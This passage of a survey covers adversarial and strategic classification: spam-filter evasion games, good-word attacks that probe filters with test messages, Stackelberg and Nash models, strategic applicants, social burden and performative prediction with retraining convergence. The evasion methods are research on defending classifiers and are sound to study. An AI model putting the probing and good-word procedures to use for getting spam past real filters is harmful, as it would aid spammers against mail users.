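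Suppose "meeting" is a strong sign of legitimate mail, so spammers add it to all their messages. The word is then common in spam, and a model trained on that round's mail no longer treats it as a good sign. The spammers drop it and add other words. Now spam rarely contains "meeting" while legitimate senders still use it, so the next model treats it as a good sign again, and the spammers return to it. The word's weight and the filter's utility swing back and forth every other round.

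The planning filter did better than the plain one in every round, by the widest margin when the penalty was 1,000. Real filters might not cycle in this way. Each new model learned only from the latest round of mail, and a filter that kept older mail would still have examples of spam containing "meeting". The spammer also always attacked the latest filter without planning for the next one.

Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists if every change to a message either lowers the spammer's payoff by one unit or is impossible. But computing it requires the probability of every possible message, and finding equilibria in the general game is infeasible because there are too many possible strategies. Using an equilibrium strategy also means assuming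 that the opponent plays perfectly, which they considered highly unrealistic for spam. They therefore modeled the two sides as taking turns.

### A spammer who has to find out

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) objected to the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their spammer opens an account that the filter protects, sends test messages and watches which ones arrive. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers. The aim is to find a small change that gets one advertisement past the filter, which can take much less knowledge than reconstructing the filter.

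Lowd and Meek proved that for filters that add up word weights, such as naive Bayes, finding out whether a given word can ever affect the decision is NP-hard. A spammer can still find a good disguise without knowing this. The spammer starts from a legitimate message, which passes the filter but advertises nothing, and lists every word in which it differs from the ideal advertisement. The spammer then undoes these differences one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still gets through. Next, the spammer tries to replace two of the remaining differences with a single new one, and continues until no step helps.

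If all changes are equally hard to make, the final disguise needs at most twice as many as the best possible one. If a disguise existed with fewer than half as many changes, its strongest change would have more effect on the filter than the two weakest changes in the spammer's version combined. The spammer would then have replaced those two with the stronger one instead of stopping.

Lowd and Meek trained two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that their recipients had labelled. The maximum entropy filter is a form of logistic regression. Like naive Bayes, it adds up word weights, but training sets those weights to predict the label directly. Lowd and Meek ran the procedure 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

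| Words available to the spammer | Filter | Median changes needed | Median test messages | Most test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Logistic regression | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Logistic regression | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
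| 1,000 at random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Logistic regression | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In more than half the runs, the disguise changed at most 17% more words than the best possible one, and it never changed more than 50% more. These figures leave out the runs that failed at the start because the spammer never found a word that changed the decision, which happened in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against logistic regression. Finding a disguise for one advertisement took thousands of test messages, and a mail provider would have a fair chance of noticing them. Lowd and Meek designed the procedure to be easy to analyse and expected that a spammer with some knowledge of email could manage with far fewer.

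Lowd and Meek's companion paper on the same Hotmail data, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, describes how a spammer can find a list of good words that will work in many messages. The spammer first finds two messages that differ by one word, one that the filter barely blocks and one that it barely delivers. The spammer then adds dictionary words to the blocked message, one at a time. Any word that gets the message delivered is a good word, so testing each word takes a single message. Adding 30 words from such lists got half of the blocked spam past either filter.

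Spammers who get no feedback have to guess which words will help. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. Lowd and Meek attribute this to the many spammers who were already adding random words, which had made a typical dictionary word slightly more common in spam than in legitimate mail. This is a sign of endogenous shift in real mail. Adding common English words did help, but a typical blocked message needed between 845 and 2,110 of them to get through, depending on the filter and the source of the word list.

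Words that are much more common in ordinary English than in spam worked better. When the spammer picked them by comparing spam with Reuters news articles, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes, but the spammer needed 735 against logistic regression. With a list based on Usenet discussions, the spammer needed 257 words against naive Bayes and 149 against logistic regression. A spammer who doesn't know the type of filter can't tell which list to choose. Keeping the filter secret therefore makes the attack harder, though a spammer with a test account can avoid most of that difficulty.

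A filter that does better on an ordinary accuracy test can be easier to evade. When Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But it gave some words very large weights, and a spammer who could find those words needed fewer changes to get past it. In all the attacks, the filter stayed the same while the spammer experimented. In preliminary tests, frequent retraining made good-word attacks less effective, especially when the researchers duplicated the most recent examples to give them more weight.

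### Committing to a filter that senders can study

A spammer who can test a filter this thoroughly is in effect moving second. Brückner and Scheffer therefore modelled spam filtering in 2011 as a Stackelberg game, with the designer moving first. The designer chooses a vector of word weights w, and a message with features x gets the score w·x, with higher scores meaning spam. All senders, honest ones included, prefer lower scores, but changing a message costs them something. With the simplest version of their preferences and equal weight on every message, the sender of x picks the altered features x̂ that minimise

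w·x̂ + (ρ/2)‖x̂ − x‖²

where ρ sets how expensive changes are. The solution is x̂ = x − w/ρ, so every score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ. A designer who knows this has a reason to avoid large weights. Doubling all the weights doubles the difference in score between spam and legitimate mail, but it quadruples the amount by which senders lower their scores.

In this version, a sender gains from a lower score even when the message would have been delivered anyway. Brückner and Scheffer also used a logistic version, in which the gain levels off once the score is low, so honest senders hardly change their mail. At the lowest penalty they tried for changing a message, the model's spammers added 14.6 words per message and deleted 17.6, while its honest senders added 1.4 and deleted 1.6.

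Games of this kind are generally very hard to solve because one optimisation problem sits inside another. Brückner and Scheffer reduced theirs to a single smooth problem that standard software can handle, although the software may find only a local optimum. The reduction relies on letting senders in the model choose any point in the feature space, including combinations of word values that no real message could have.

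Their experiments used real email in order of arrival. Three collections covered between about three and seven years each, and a fourth, TREC 2007, covered about three months. For each collection, they trained the filters on samples of 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the 4,000 oldest emails, then tested them on all later email, divided into 20 periods. On the three long collections, the Stackelberg filters with simple and logistic preferences did better than a standard support vector machine (another method that separates classes with a weighted sum) and logistic regression. On TREC 2007 they had little advantage. Brückner and Scheffer think the period was too short for the mail to change much.

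Over the 80 test periods in all four collections, the logistic Stackelberg filter was significantly better than the support vector machine 69 times and significantly worse 6 times. The count was 57 to 5 against ordinary logistic regression, and 48 to 9 against a Stackelberg filter that assumed senders wanted to do it as much harm as possible. It was 16 to 14 against a filter based on a Nash equilibrium, where both sides choose at the same time, so senders don't see the filter first. On this evidence, modelling the senders' aims correctly mattered much more than modelling the order of moves correctly.

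The size of the benefit is uncertain for two reasons. The advantage over ordinary filters shrank as the training sets grew, and mail providers have far more than 400 labelled messages. The emails were also historical, so their senders may have been reacting to the filters of the day but could not have been reacting to the filters under test. The experiment shows that planning for a response helped with the way real mail changed over several years, but it doesn't show how spammers would have responded to a Stackelberg filter in use.

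The Nash approach can fail when a game has several equilibria, because both sides can do arbitrarily badly if each plays its part of a different one. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, identify conditions under which the game has only one equilibrium. Even under these conditions, the designer has to assume that spammers act rationally and cannot test the filter beforehand. Lowd and Meek's experiments cast doubt on the second assumption.

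### Does the contest have an end?

The cycle of adaptation between spammer and filter can end at a point where neither side gains by changing again. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton point out in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning* that a stricter filter blocks more legitimate mail, and a more heavily disguised advertisement sells less. Their longer 2010 paper, *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, gives the example of a program that detects hijacked computers by the number of emails they send. The attacker sends fewer emails to avoid detection, but only as long as the attack remains profitable, while the defender lowers the alarm threshold until it starts to catch too many ordinary users.

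In their game the spammer moves first, and the designer then refits the filter to the new mail. The spammer chooses the change that will be most profitable after the refit, so a word that works only until the next update has little appeal. The spammer in the cycling game lacked this foresight. Kantarcioglu and colleagues state a theorem that once the two sides reach the equilibrium, neither will change its behaviour in later rounds. But the theorem assumes that the spammer expects the filter to respond. A spammer who treats the latest filter as fixed may still see a profitable change, which can restart the cycle.

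Brückner and Scheffer object to this order of moves because the designer's problem becomes easy if spammers reveal how they will change their mail before the designer chooses a filter. They argue that this leaves out what makes spam difficult. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues reply, in effect, that the designer has already chosen which features to monitor before the game begins, and afterwards only adjusts the settings. The two orders may suit different decisions. An owner who retrains a filter every night is responding to changes the spammers have already made, but an expensive choice, such as whether to maintain a list of blocked addresses, is made before the spammers respond and stays in place for a long time.

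For choices of the second kind, the equilibrium can reverse the ranking of features. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues compare three invented features, each with one bell-shaped distribution for good items and another for bad items. Each bad item is originally worth 1 to the adversary, who can rescale its values, but each unit of change reduces the profit. The initial errors in the table follow from the distributions.

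| Feature | Profit lost per unit of change | Error before the adversary responds | Error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| B | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| C | 0 | 7% | 23% |

An engineer who picked features using stored data would choose feature C, which separates the classes best at first but ends up the worst of the three because the adversary can change it without effort. Feature A is so hard to change that the adversary mostly leaves it alone, but it wasn't very informative to begin with. Feature B is the best choice, even though C has a lower initial error and A is harder to change.

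The wording of a message is like feature C because a spammer can easily change it. The address of the sending computer is harder to change. Kantarcioglu and colleagues attribute a fall in the proportion of spam in 2005 to defences of this kind, namely checks on the sender's address and blocks on the network port that home computers use to send mail directly. They cite the fall as support for their model, but a single episode with several possible causes can't establish it.

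They also tried the method on 5,850 loan applications from the online lender Lending Club's website. A naive Bayes classifier told good loans from bad ones with 89.95% accuracy. When bad applicants could change every attribute for free, accuracy at the estimated equilibrium fell to about 61%. When it cost $500 to improve any of five attributes, such as the credit score, by one level, accuracy was 72.28%, and costs between $300 and $600 gave similar results. A lender who prepared for the worst case, in which all changes are free, would therefore be too pessimistic and might needlessly raise interest rates and drive away good borrowers.

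The researchers calculated the applicants' responses one attribute at a time, using assumed costs, rather than observing them. They also built part of the bad class by taking applications that the lender had removed, cutting the stated incomes to a third and tripling the debt ratios. Some of the initial accuracy probably reflects those edits. The gap between 61% and 72% is more informative because the two calculations start from the same data and differ only in the assumed cost of changing an application.

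## What happens when applicants change themselves to suit a classifier?

Unlike spammers, many loan applicants, job seekers and prospective pupils who alter their records deserve the decision they want. A borrower who is sure to repay may still have to alter a credit record to satisfy a rule that the lender made strict because of other borrowers. Researchers in strategic classification first studied how an institution can stay accurate when people respond like this. Later researchers studied how the resulting rules burden applicants, and whether the changes applicants make are always bad.

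### Jury and Contestant

Hardt and colleagues call the two players in their Stackelberg game Jury and Contestant. Jury starts with unaltered examples, each with its correct label h(x), and publishes a classifier f. Contestant then replaces the features x with a best response Δ(x), at a cost that both players know. Jury gets a decision right when f(Δ(x)) = h(x), meaning that the classifier gives the altered features the correct label for the original ones. Hardt and colleagues assume that altering the features never changes the correct label.

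In the example of the school that counts books, acceptance is still worth 2 more than rejection, but now the qualified children are those from homes with more than 100 books. Each extra book costs 0.04, so every family will add fewer than 50. If the school requires 101 books, any family with at least 52 can get in. If it requires 150, it classifies every family correctly, and only qualified families with fewer than 150 still buy books to get in.

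### Which costs make the problem easy

The school can find its threshold easily because the cost has a simple form. Hardt and colleagues call a cost function separable if

c(x, y) = max{0, c<sub>2</sub>(y) − c<sub>1</sub>(x)}

so that one number describes where a person starts and another describes the target. In the school example, both numbers are 0.04 times the number of books.

Under separable costs, everyone who moves can aim for the same target, the accepted features with the lowest c<sub>2</sub>. If that lowest value is s, the classifier ends up accepting exactly the people with c<sub>1</sub>(x) > s − 2. Nothing else about the classifier affects who gets in, so Jury can do equally well with a threshold on c<sub>2</sub>, however complicated the correct labels are. The algorithm goes through the thresholds that matter for the training examples, counts the errors each would produce after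 everyone has responded, and keeps the one with the fewest. With enough examples, its accuracy comes as close as Jury likes to the best that any classifier could achieve against the same responses.

Sundaram and colleagues explain the same result using the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Families with a higher VC dimension generally need more training examples. When people respond under separable costs, the dimension is at most 2 for any family of classifiers.

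The best achievable accuracy may still be poor. Suppose the school also counts museum tickets, which cost 0.01 each, and the cost of changing a family's books and tickets depends only on their total value. A family can then exchange 10 books for 40 tickets for free, so the school can't use the difference between books and tickets, even if only books predict success. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, criticise a similar assumption in related work. They point out that a student cannot freely trade a worse record of extracurricular activities for a higher score on the SAT, an American admissions test.

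Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard for general costs, even if Jury knows everyone's correct label and the costs behave like distances. In their proof, every change costs either 1.5, which makes it worth making, or 2.5, which does not. Accepting one set of features lets in everyone who can reach it for 1.5, whether qualified or not, and some unqualified people can reach several such sets. Jury has to find a combination of sets that lets in many qualified people and few others, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. The proof concerns a margin of error that shrinks as the population grows, so it does not rule out an efficient way to find rougher solutions.

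Some costs fall between these cases. If people can choose the lowest-cost option among k ways to change, each with a separable cost, a version of the algorithm still works, but its running time grows exponentially with k.

A learner can also need more examples when people respond to the classifier. Sundaram and colleagues showed that if the cost of the same change may vary from person to person, the VC dimension of linear classifiers can become infinite with only two features. The usual guarantee that a learner will succeed with enough examples then no longer applies. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs a very simple family of classifiers that becomes unlearnable once people respond, even though the costs are also very simple.

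### A test on review spam

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on spammers rather than applicants. They used 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. They kept the 15 most informative of the 60 available features and put them on a common scale. They then gave each feature a cost for changing it, which mostly represented lost revenue. Removing web addresses or phone numbers cost 1 per standard deviation, because a spam message usually needs them, while adding words or capital letters cost only 0.1. The researchers chose these values by judgement and did not try to make them realistic.

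The researchers compared their classifier with a linear support vector machine, which does not account for gaming. The support vector machine would have done very badly if the assumed costs had been exactly right, so the researchers made the comparison harder for their own method. They gave it the wrong cost coefficients, in one set of tests about 23 degrees away from the true direction, and added a term to the true cost that was missing from the assumed cost. Their classifier was still more accurate, even when the spammers could change their features only a little. A hybrid that mixed the support vector machine's weights into the assumed costs often did better still.

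The spammers in this test were simulated and always found the best response to the classifier they faced. The results therefore show that the method can tolerate errors in the costs, but not whether real spammers would respond this way.

### Learning when the costs are unknown

A real school would not know how much each family is willing to spend, and might never see how many books a family had before hearing about the rule. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner in this position. In each round, the learner publishes a linear classifier, and one person arrives who may have changed their features in response. The learner sees only the resulting features, not the person's original features or their cost of changing them, both of which may differ widely between people.

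These records, like stored attacks on a spam filter, show only how people responded to the rule in force. If a school asks for 101 books, many families will own exactly 101, but most of them would have bought one more if the school had asked for 102.

Dong and colleagues measure success by Stackelberg regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the loss that the best single classifier in hindsight would have had if people had responded to it. For a broad family of cost functions, their algorithm's loss approaches that of the best classifier over many rounds. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) lists a 2020 paper by Chen, Liu and Podimata as having the same aim. Because learning this way takes many rounds, it is easier for a website than for a school that admits pupils once a year.

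### Gaming or real improvement?

All these methods treat a change in features as a disguise. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) object that a test can also lead people to study. A rule whose outcome nobody can influence would prevent gaming, but it would also give nobody a reason to improve. In their model, an evaluator sees features such as marks but not the effort behind them, and wants a rule that directs people's effort towards something useful.

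Their main example is a course with a test and homework. Studying improves both marks. Cheating improves only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet improves only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If only the test counts, the student does best by cheating. If both marks count equally, an hour of study raises the average by 2 points, while an hour of cheating or copying raises it by 1.5. Studying is the best choice whenever the test makes up between one third and two thirds of the grade.

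If an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark, no choice of weights would make the student study. The student could replace that hour with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same marks and have 20 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, in general, if people can replace the desired effort with less effort of other kinds and do at least as well on every feature, no rule that rewards higher feature values will make them choose the desired effort. If they can't, some weighted sum of the features will, so a more complicated rule never succeeds where every weighted sum fails.

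To choose the weights, the teacher has to know how each kind of effort affects each mark. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that nobody can do without this kind of causal knowledge. They imagine a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Being skilled may lead engineers to contribute more, or contributing may make them more skilled. Either could explain the correlation between skill and contributions in the company's records, but rewarding contributions would produce better engineers only in the second case.

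Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a classifier f brings about as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

where Y is the quality that the institution cares about, such as engineering skill. If I(f) is positive, f encourages improvement; otherwise it encourages gaming. They proved that anyone with a general method for finding classifiers that encourage improvement could use it to work out which variables cause which. Finding such classifiers is therefore at least as hard as causal discovery, which usually takes experiments or strong assumptions.

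Whether a rule leads people to improve depends on how hard each change is for them, as well as on which features cause quality and which are only symptoms of it. Suppose an insurer rewards customers for a low resting pulse, which is a sign of fitness but not a cause. The reward still makes people fitter if exercise is the easiest way to lower their pulse, but not if taking a pill is easier. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that even a sensible-looking incentive, rewarding employees for punctuality, did not make them more productive.

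Later work makes applicants' improvement part of the learning problem. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) gives a learning algorithm for cases where some features affect the outcome and others merely correlate with it. The algorithm has to account for changes in both people's features and their true labels. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) examines which linear classifiers encourage desirable kinds of effort when features affect one another. Finding such a classifier can be computationally difficult even when everyone knows the classifier and the causal relations. The paper also considers people who know only part of this, which is closer to the position of most applicants.

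### Who pays for accuracy?

Where changes bring no improvement, the money that qualified people spend on them is simply wasted. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this waste as social burden:

B(f) = E[min<sub>x′: f(x′)=1</sub> c(x, x′) | y = 1]

It is the average cost qualified people would have to bear to get accepted, whether or not they decide to bear it.

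In the school example, suppose that half the families are qualified and own between 100 and 200 books, spread evenly over that range. The other half are unqualified and own between 0 and 100, also spread evenly. Each book still costs 0.04.

| Books required | Families wrongly classified | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 0 |
| 125 | 12.5% | 0.125 |
| 150 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 175 | 12.5% | 1.125 |

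Raising the requirement from 100 to 125 removes half the errors. Raising it further to 150 removes the other half but adds three times as much burden as the first increase. Beyond 150, accuracy and burden both get worse because some qualified families no longer meet the requirement.

Milli and colleagues proved that this conflict is general if it costs applicants more to look more qualified and nothing to look less so. Any rule that is more accurate than the one that would be best without gaming then also increases the social burden. The most accurate rule, the Stackelberg solution, has the highest burden of all the rules worth considering. They argue that institutions should often choose a rule between these two. An aid agency after a disaster, for example, has too few supplies to give them to people who don't need them, but it also shouldn't make victims go to great expense to prove their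 need.

A Nash equilibrium can impose a lower burden. With the numbers in the table, any requirement from 125 to 150 books is an equilibrium. At 125, half the families who bought books to reach exactly 125 are qualified, so the school would gain nothing by turning them away.

The burden may also fall unevenly. Suppose a second group of families has the same spread of books but pays 0.08 for each added book, so its members will add fewer than 25. If the school must use one requirement for everybody, it can't classify both groups correctly. At 150, it rejects qualified second-group families with between 100 and 125 books. At 125, it classifies the second group correctly but admits unqualified first-group families with more than 75 books. At 140, it makes both errors. Hu and colleagues proved more generally that when one group has higher costs, every classifier worth using can wrongly accept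 only members of the lower-cost group and wrongly reject only members of the higher-cost group.

Subsidising the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off and benefit only the institution. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, features run from 0 to 1 and acceptance is worth 1. Without a subsidy, the institution's best threshold is about 0.398, which classifies the disadvantaged group perfectly. If the institution may offer a subsidy, its best plan is to pay about 44% of that group's costs and raise the threshold to about 0.546. Members who start between 0.3 and 0.348 are qualified but are now rejected. A member who starts at 0.35 is still accepted but, even with the subsidy, pays about 0.99 instead of 0.47. The advantaged group does worse because it faces the higher threshold without a subsidy. Hu and colleagues note that the institution could prevent this by keeping its standard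 the same when it introduces the subsidy.

Two groups that face the same costs may still bear unequal burdens if their features differ. Milli and colleagues studied 301,536 American credit scores and records of who later failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. If every point costs the same to gain, creditworthy black borrowers therefore face a higher average cost to reach a lender's threshold, and the gap widens as the threshold rises. It widens faster if each point also costs them more. The difference in scores comes from the data, but Milli and colleagues assumed the cost of a point, so the study does not estimate borrowers' actual costs.

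*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) considers a series of levels in which promotion and relegation reward improvement over time. It requires that people who start with different attributes can reach equal long-term outcomes. It acknowledges that, even with this requirement, the scheme could disadvantage groups for whom effort is harder.

### Do people really respond this precisely?

Nearly all of these results assume that people know the rule and calculate the best response to it. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that this assumption leads to false predictions. If the requirement were 150 books, every family with between 101 and 149 would buy exactly enough to reach it. Many families would then have exactly 150 books, and none would have just under 150. Differences in cost would not fill this gap completely, because a family one book short would pay almost nothing to reach 150.

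Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for such spikes and gaps in earlier studies. In American credit data from 2003, a score of 620 was a common cutoff for loans at the best rates, but the distribution of scores looked continuous there. The review site Yelp rounds ratings to the nearest half star, and the unrounded ratings also showed no significant jump at the rounding thresholds. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did show jumps at the pass marks until 2012, because teachers were raising their students' failing scores just enough to pass. The jumps disappeared after the authorities reformed the grading.

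The exam case suggests that people respond precisely when they know the cutoff and fully control the number, as the teachers did. The credit data are weaker evidence because, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, lenders may use different cutoffs and other information. A field experiment in Kenya supports their view more directly, because people's responses varied widely even when they could see the exact rule.

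If some people don't respond, the standard model can recommend too strict a rule. Suppose that 60% of the families in the table never buy books for the sake of admission. If the school requires 150 books, it wrongly rejects all the qualified families in this group that have fewer, and misclassifies 15% of all families. If it requires 100, it misclassifies only 10%, and no qualified family has to buy anything. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved a general version of this for thresholds on a single feature, covering all models in which people never spend more than acceptance is worth to them and never do worse when the threshold falls. Under mild conditions, assuming perfect responses leads to the highest threshold of any of these models, and so to the greatest social burden.

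They propose a model of noisy response instead. Each person makes the best response to a slightly wrong version of the rule, θ + ξ, where ξ is random and averages zero. A family with 120 books might believe that the school requires 140, buy 20 and still miss the real requirement of 150. Another might aim for 160 and buy more than it needs. These mistakes spread out the spike and fill in the gap below the threshold. For the same limit on what people will spend, the best threshold is lower than under perfect responses and approaches the standard answer as the noise shrinks.

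The designer of such a rule has to estimate the amount of noise as well as the costs. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that information about individuals is enough to estimate both, so an institution could in principle find a good rule without first trying bad ones on real applicants. The estimates are reliable only if people's mistakes average out. If most families had heard a false rumour that the school wanted 200 books, they would err in the same direction, and the model would predict the wrong response.

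## Does retraining on fresh data ever settle down?

When a deployed model starts to fail, engineers usually collect recent data, retrain and deploy the result. If the old model caused the change in the data, the new one will cause another, and they will have to retrain again. In the simulated spam contest on Ling-Spam this never ended. Perdomo and colleagues worked out conditions under which it does. They write one round of retraining as

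θ<sub>t+1</sub> = argmin<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>z∼D(θ<sub>t</sub>)</sub>[ℓ(z; θ)]

The engineer deploys θ<sub>t</sub>, collects the data that result, and picks the parameters with the lowest expected loss on those data. The formula assumes she collects enough data to know the whole distribution.

Economists asked a similar question about forecasts. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast will come true even after publication if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. On a graph of the outcome against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left side to the right must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. This proves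 that such a forecast exists, but not that repeated correction will lead to it.

### A coin that follows its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin. Each toss comes with a feature x, either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θx. The true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. We set both μ and ε to 0.2 and use squared error as the loss.

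Before any forecast is deployed, the best value of θ is 0.2. Deploying it raises the coin's bias to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, so the engineer retrains and gets θ = 0.24. Deploying that model raises the bias to 0.248, and the next two models have θ = 0.248 and θ = 0.2496. The values approach 0.25, and the remaining distance shrinks to a fifth each round, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

At 0.25 the model is performatively stable, which means that retraining on the data it brings about would leave it unchanged. A performatively optimal model is one with the lowest performative risk of all. Here the risk works out as

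PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²

and its lowest point is at θ = 0.333. In general the stable value is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), so the two agree only if the forecast has no effect.

| θ | Forecast of heads when x = +1 | Actual rate of heads | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (first model) | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

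The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by almost 7 percentage points. Its risk is still lower, because the exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A lender could similarly reduce its prediction error by charging doubtful borrowers so much that they reliably default. Low performative risk is therefore good for whoever makes the predictions but may be bad for the people they concern.

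An engineer who started at the optimum would not stay there if she retrained. On the data that result from deploying θ = 0.333, a model with θ = 0.267 has a loss of 0.179, lower than her current 0.183. Once she deploys it, the coin becomes less lopsided and the loss rises to 0.186. Further retraining takes her to θ = 0.25, where retraining no longer changes the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

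In game theory, an optimal model is the Stackelberg solution, in which the designer plans for the response, while a stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium. In the school example, any requirement from 125 to 150 books was stable because the school would not want to change it, but only 150 was optimal.

### When retraining converges

The convergence theorem needs three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes:

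W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′

Here W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change, so at a distance d from the minimum, the slope of the loss is at least γd. The smoothness β is a limit on how much that slope can change when a data point or the parameters move by one unit.

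Perdomo and colleagues proved that if

ε < γ/β

then there is exactly one stable model, θ<sub>PS</sub>, and retraining approaches it from any starting point:

‖θ<sub>t</sub> − θ<sub>PS</sub>‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)<sup>t</sup> ‖θ<sub>0</sub> − θ<sub>PS</sub>‖

The proof compares two models, θ and φ, and the models G(θ) and G(φ) that retraining produces from them. The two sets of data lie at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart, so the slope of the expected loss at any given point differs between them by at most βε‖θ − φ‖. At G(φ) the slope is zero on φ's data, because G(φ) is the minimum there. (This is the simplest case, in which the minimum is not at the edge of the permitted range.) On θ's data the slope at G(φ) is therefore at most βε‖θ − φ‖. By strong convexity it is also at least γ times the distance from G(φ) to the minimum on θ's data, which is G(θ). Putting the two together gives

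‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖

Each retraining therefore shrinks the distance between any two models by at least this factor. The theorem follows by taking φ to be the stable model, which retraining does not change.

In the coin example γ = 2, and β = 2 if only the outcome changes, so the factor is ε = 0.2, the same rate at which the distance shrank. With a factor of 0.2, two rounds of retraining reduce the distance to less than a tenth of its starting value. With a factor of 0.9, this takes 22 rounds, and each one requires deploying a new model and waiting for people to respond.

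### How it fails

Without a limit on sensitivity, retraining may have no stable model to converge to. Perdomo and colleagues describe a model that forecasts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½, and 1 if it is lower. Drivers could behave like this if they all avoided a road whenever a navigation service put the chance of a jam at ½ or more. With squared error, retraining produces the forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, each wrong by 1, the largest possible error. No forecast is stable, because the outcome jumps over the diagonal on Simon's plot. The optimal forecast is ½, which is always wrong by ½.

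A small sensitivity is not enough by itself either. Suppose that the loss is βyθ, that θ may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and that the outcome is y = εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so its minimum is at whichever end of the range has the opposite sign to y. Retraining therefore jumps between 1 and −1 forever, even when ε is tiny. Strong convexity prevents this by ensuring that a small change in the data changes the best model only slightly. Perdomo and colleagues give similar counterexamples for a loss that is not smooth and for ε equal to or above γ/β. These examples prove that the theorem needs all of its conditions, but a particular system that breaks them may still settle.

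### How far the stable model is from the best one

If the loss changes by at most L for each unit that a data point moves, every stable model lies close to every optimal one:

‖θ<sub>PO</sub> − θ<sub>PS</sub>‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

This bound can be loose. In the coin example, with θ between 0 and 1 and L = 2, it allows a distance of 0.4, while the true distance is 0.083. The bound is most useful when the data respond weakly to the model, because the distance must then be small.

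As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, an engineer can check that a model is stable using only the data it brings about. To check that it is optimal, she has to know how every other model would do on the data that model would bring about. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a shop that sets prices to maximise profit. If the shop treats its current sales as fixed, it will always want to raise prices, because it ignores the customers it would lose.

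Their method estimates the missing effect by deploying slightly altered models. If the coin forecast is stable at 0.25, an engineer could deploy 0.24 for a while and then 0.26. The rate of heads when x = +1 would rise from 74.8% to 75.2%, from which she could calculate that ε is 0.2 and that the performative risk falls as θ rises. She would have seen no reason to change the forecast from the data at 0.25 alone. But she would need about 94,000 tosses under each model for the difference between the two rates to be twice its standard error. The basic method also deploys two altered models for every parameter in every round, so a filter with thousands of word weights would need thousands of deployments per round. Hamaguchi and colleagues propose a variant that needs fewer samples.

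The performative risk can have several local minima even when the loss on any fixed dataset has only one, so a method that improves the model step by step may stop at a poor solution.

### Trying it on credit data

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on records of 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, 45% of whom had defaulted on a loan. A logistic regression predicted default from 10 features. The simulated applicants could manipulate three of these: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they had. Each applicant changed these features to

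x′ = x − εθ

which is how senders respond in the simplest version of Brückner and Scheffer's spam game, with ε in place of 1/ρ. A large ε therefore means that manipulation is cheap.

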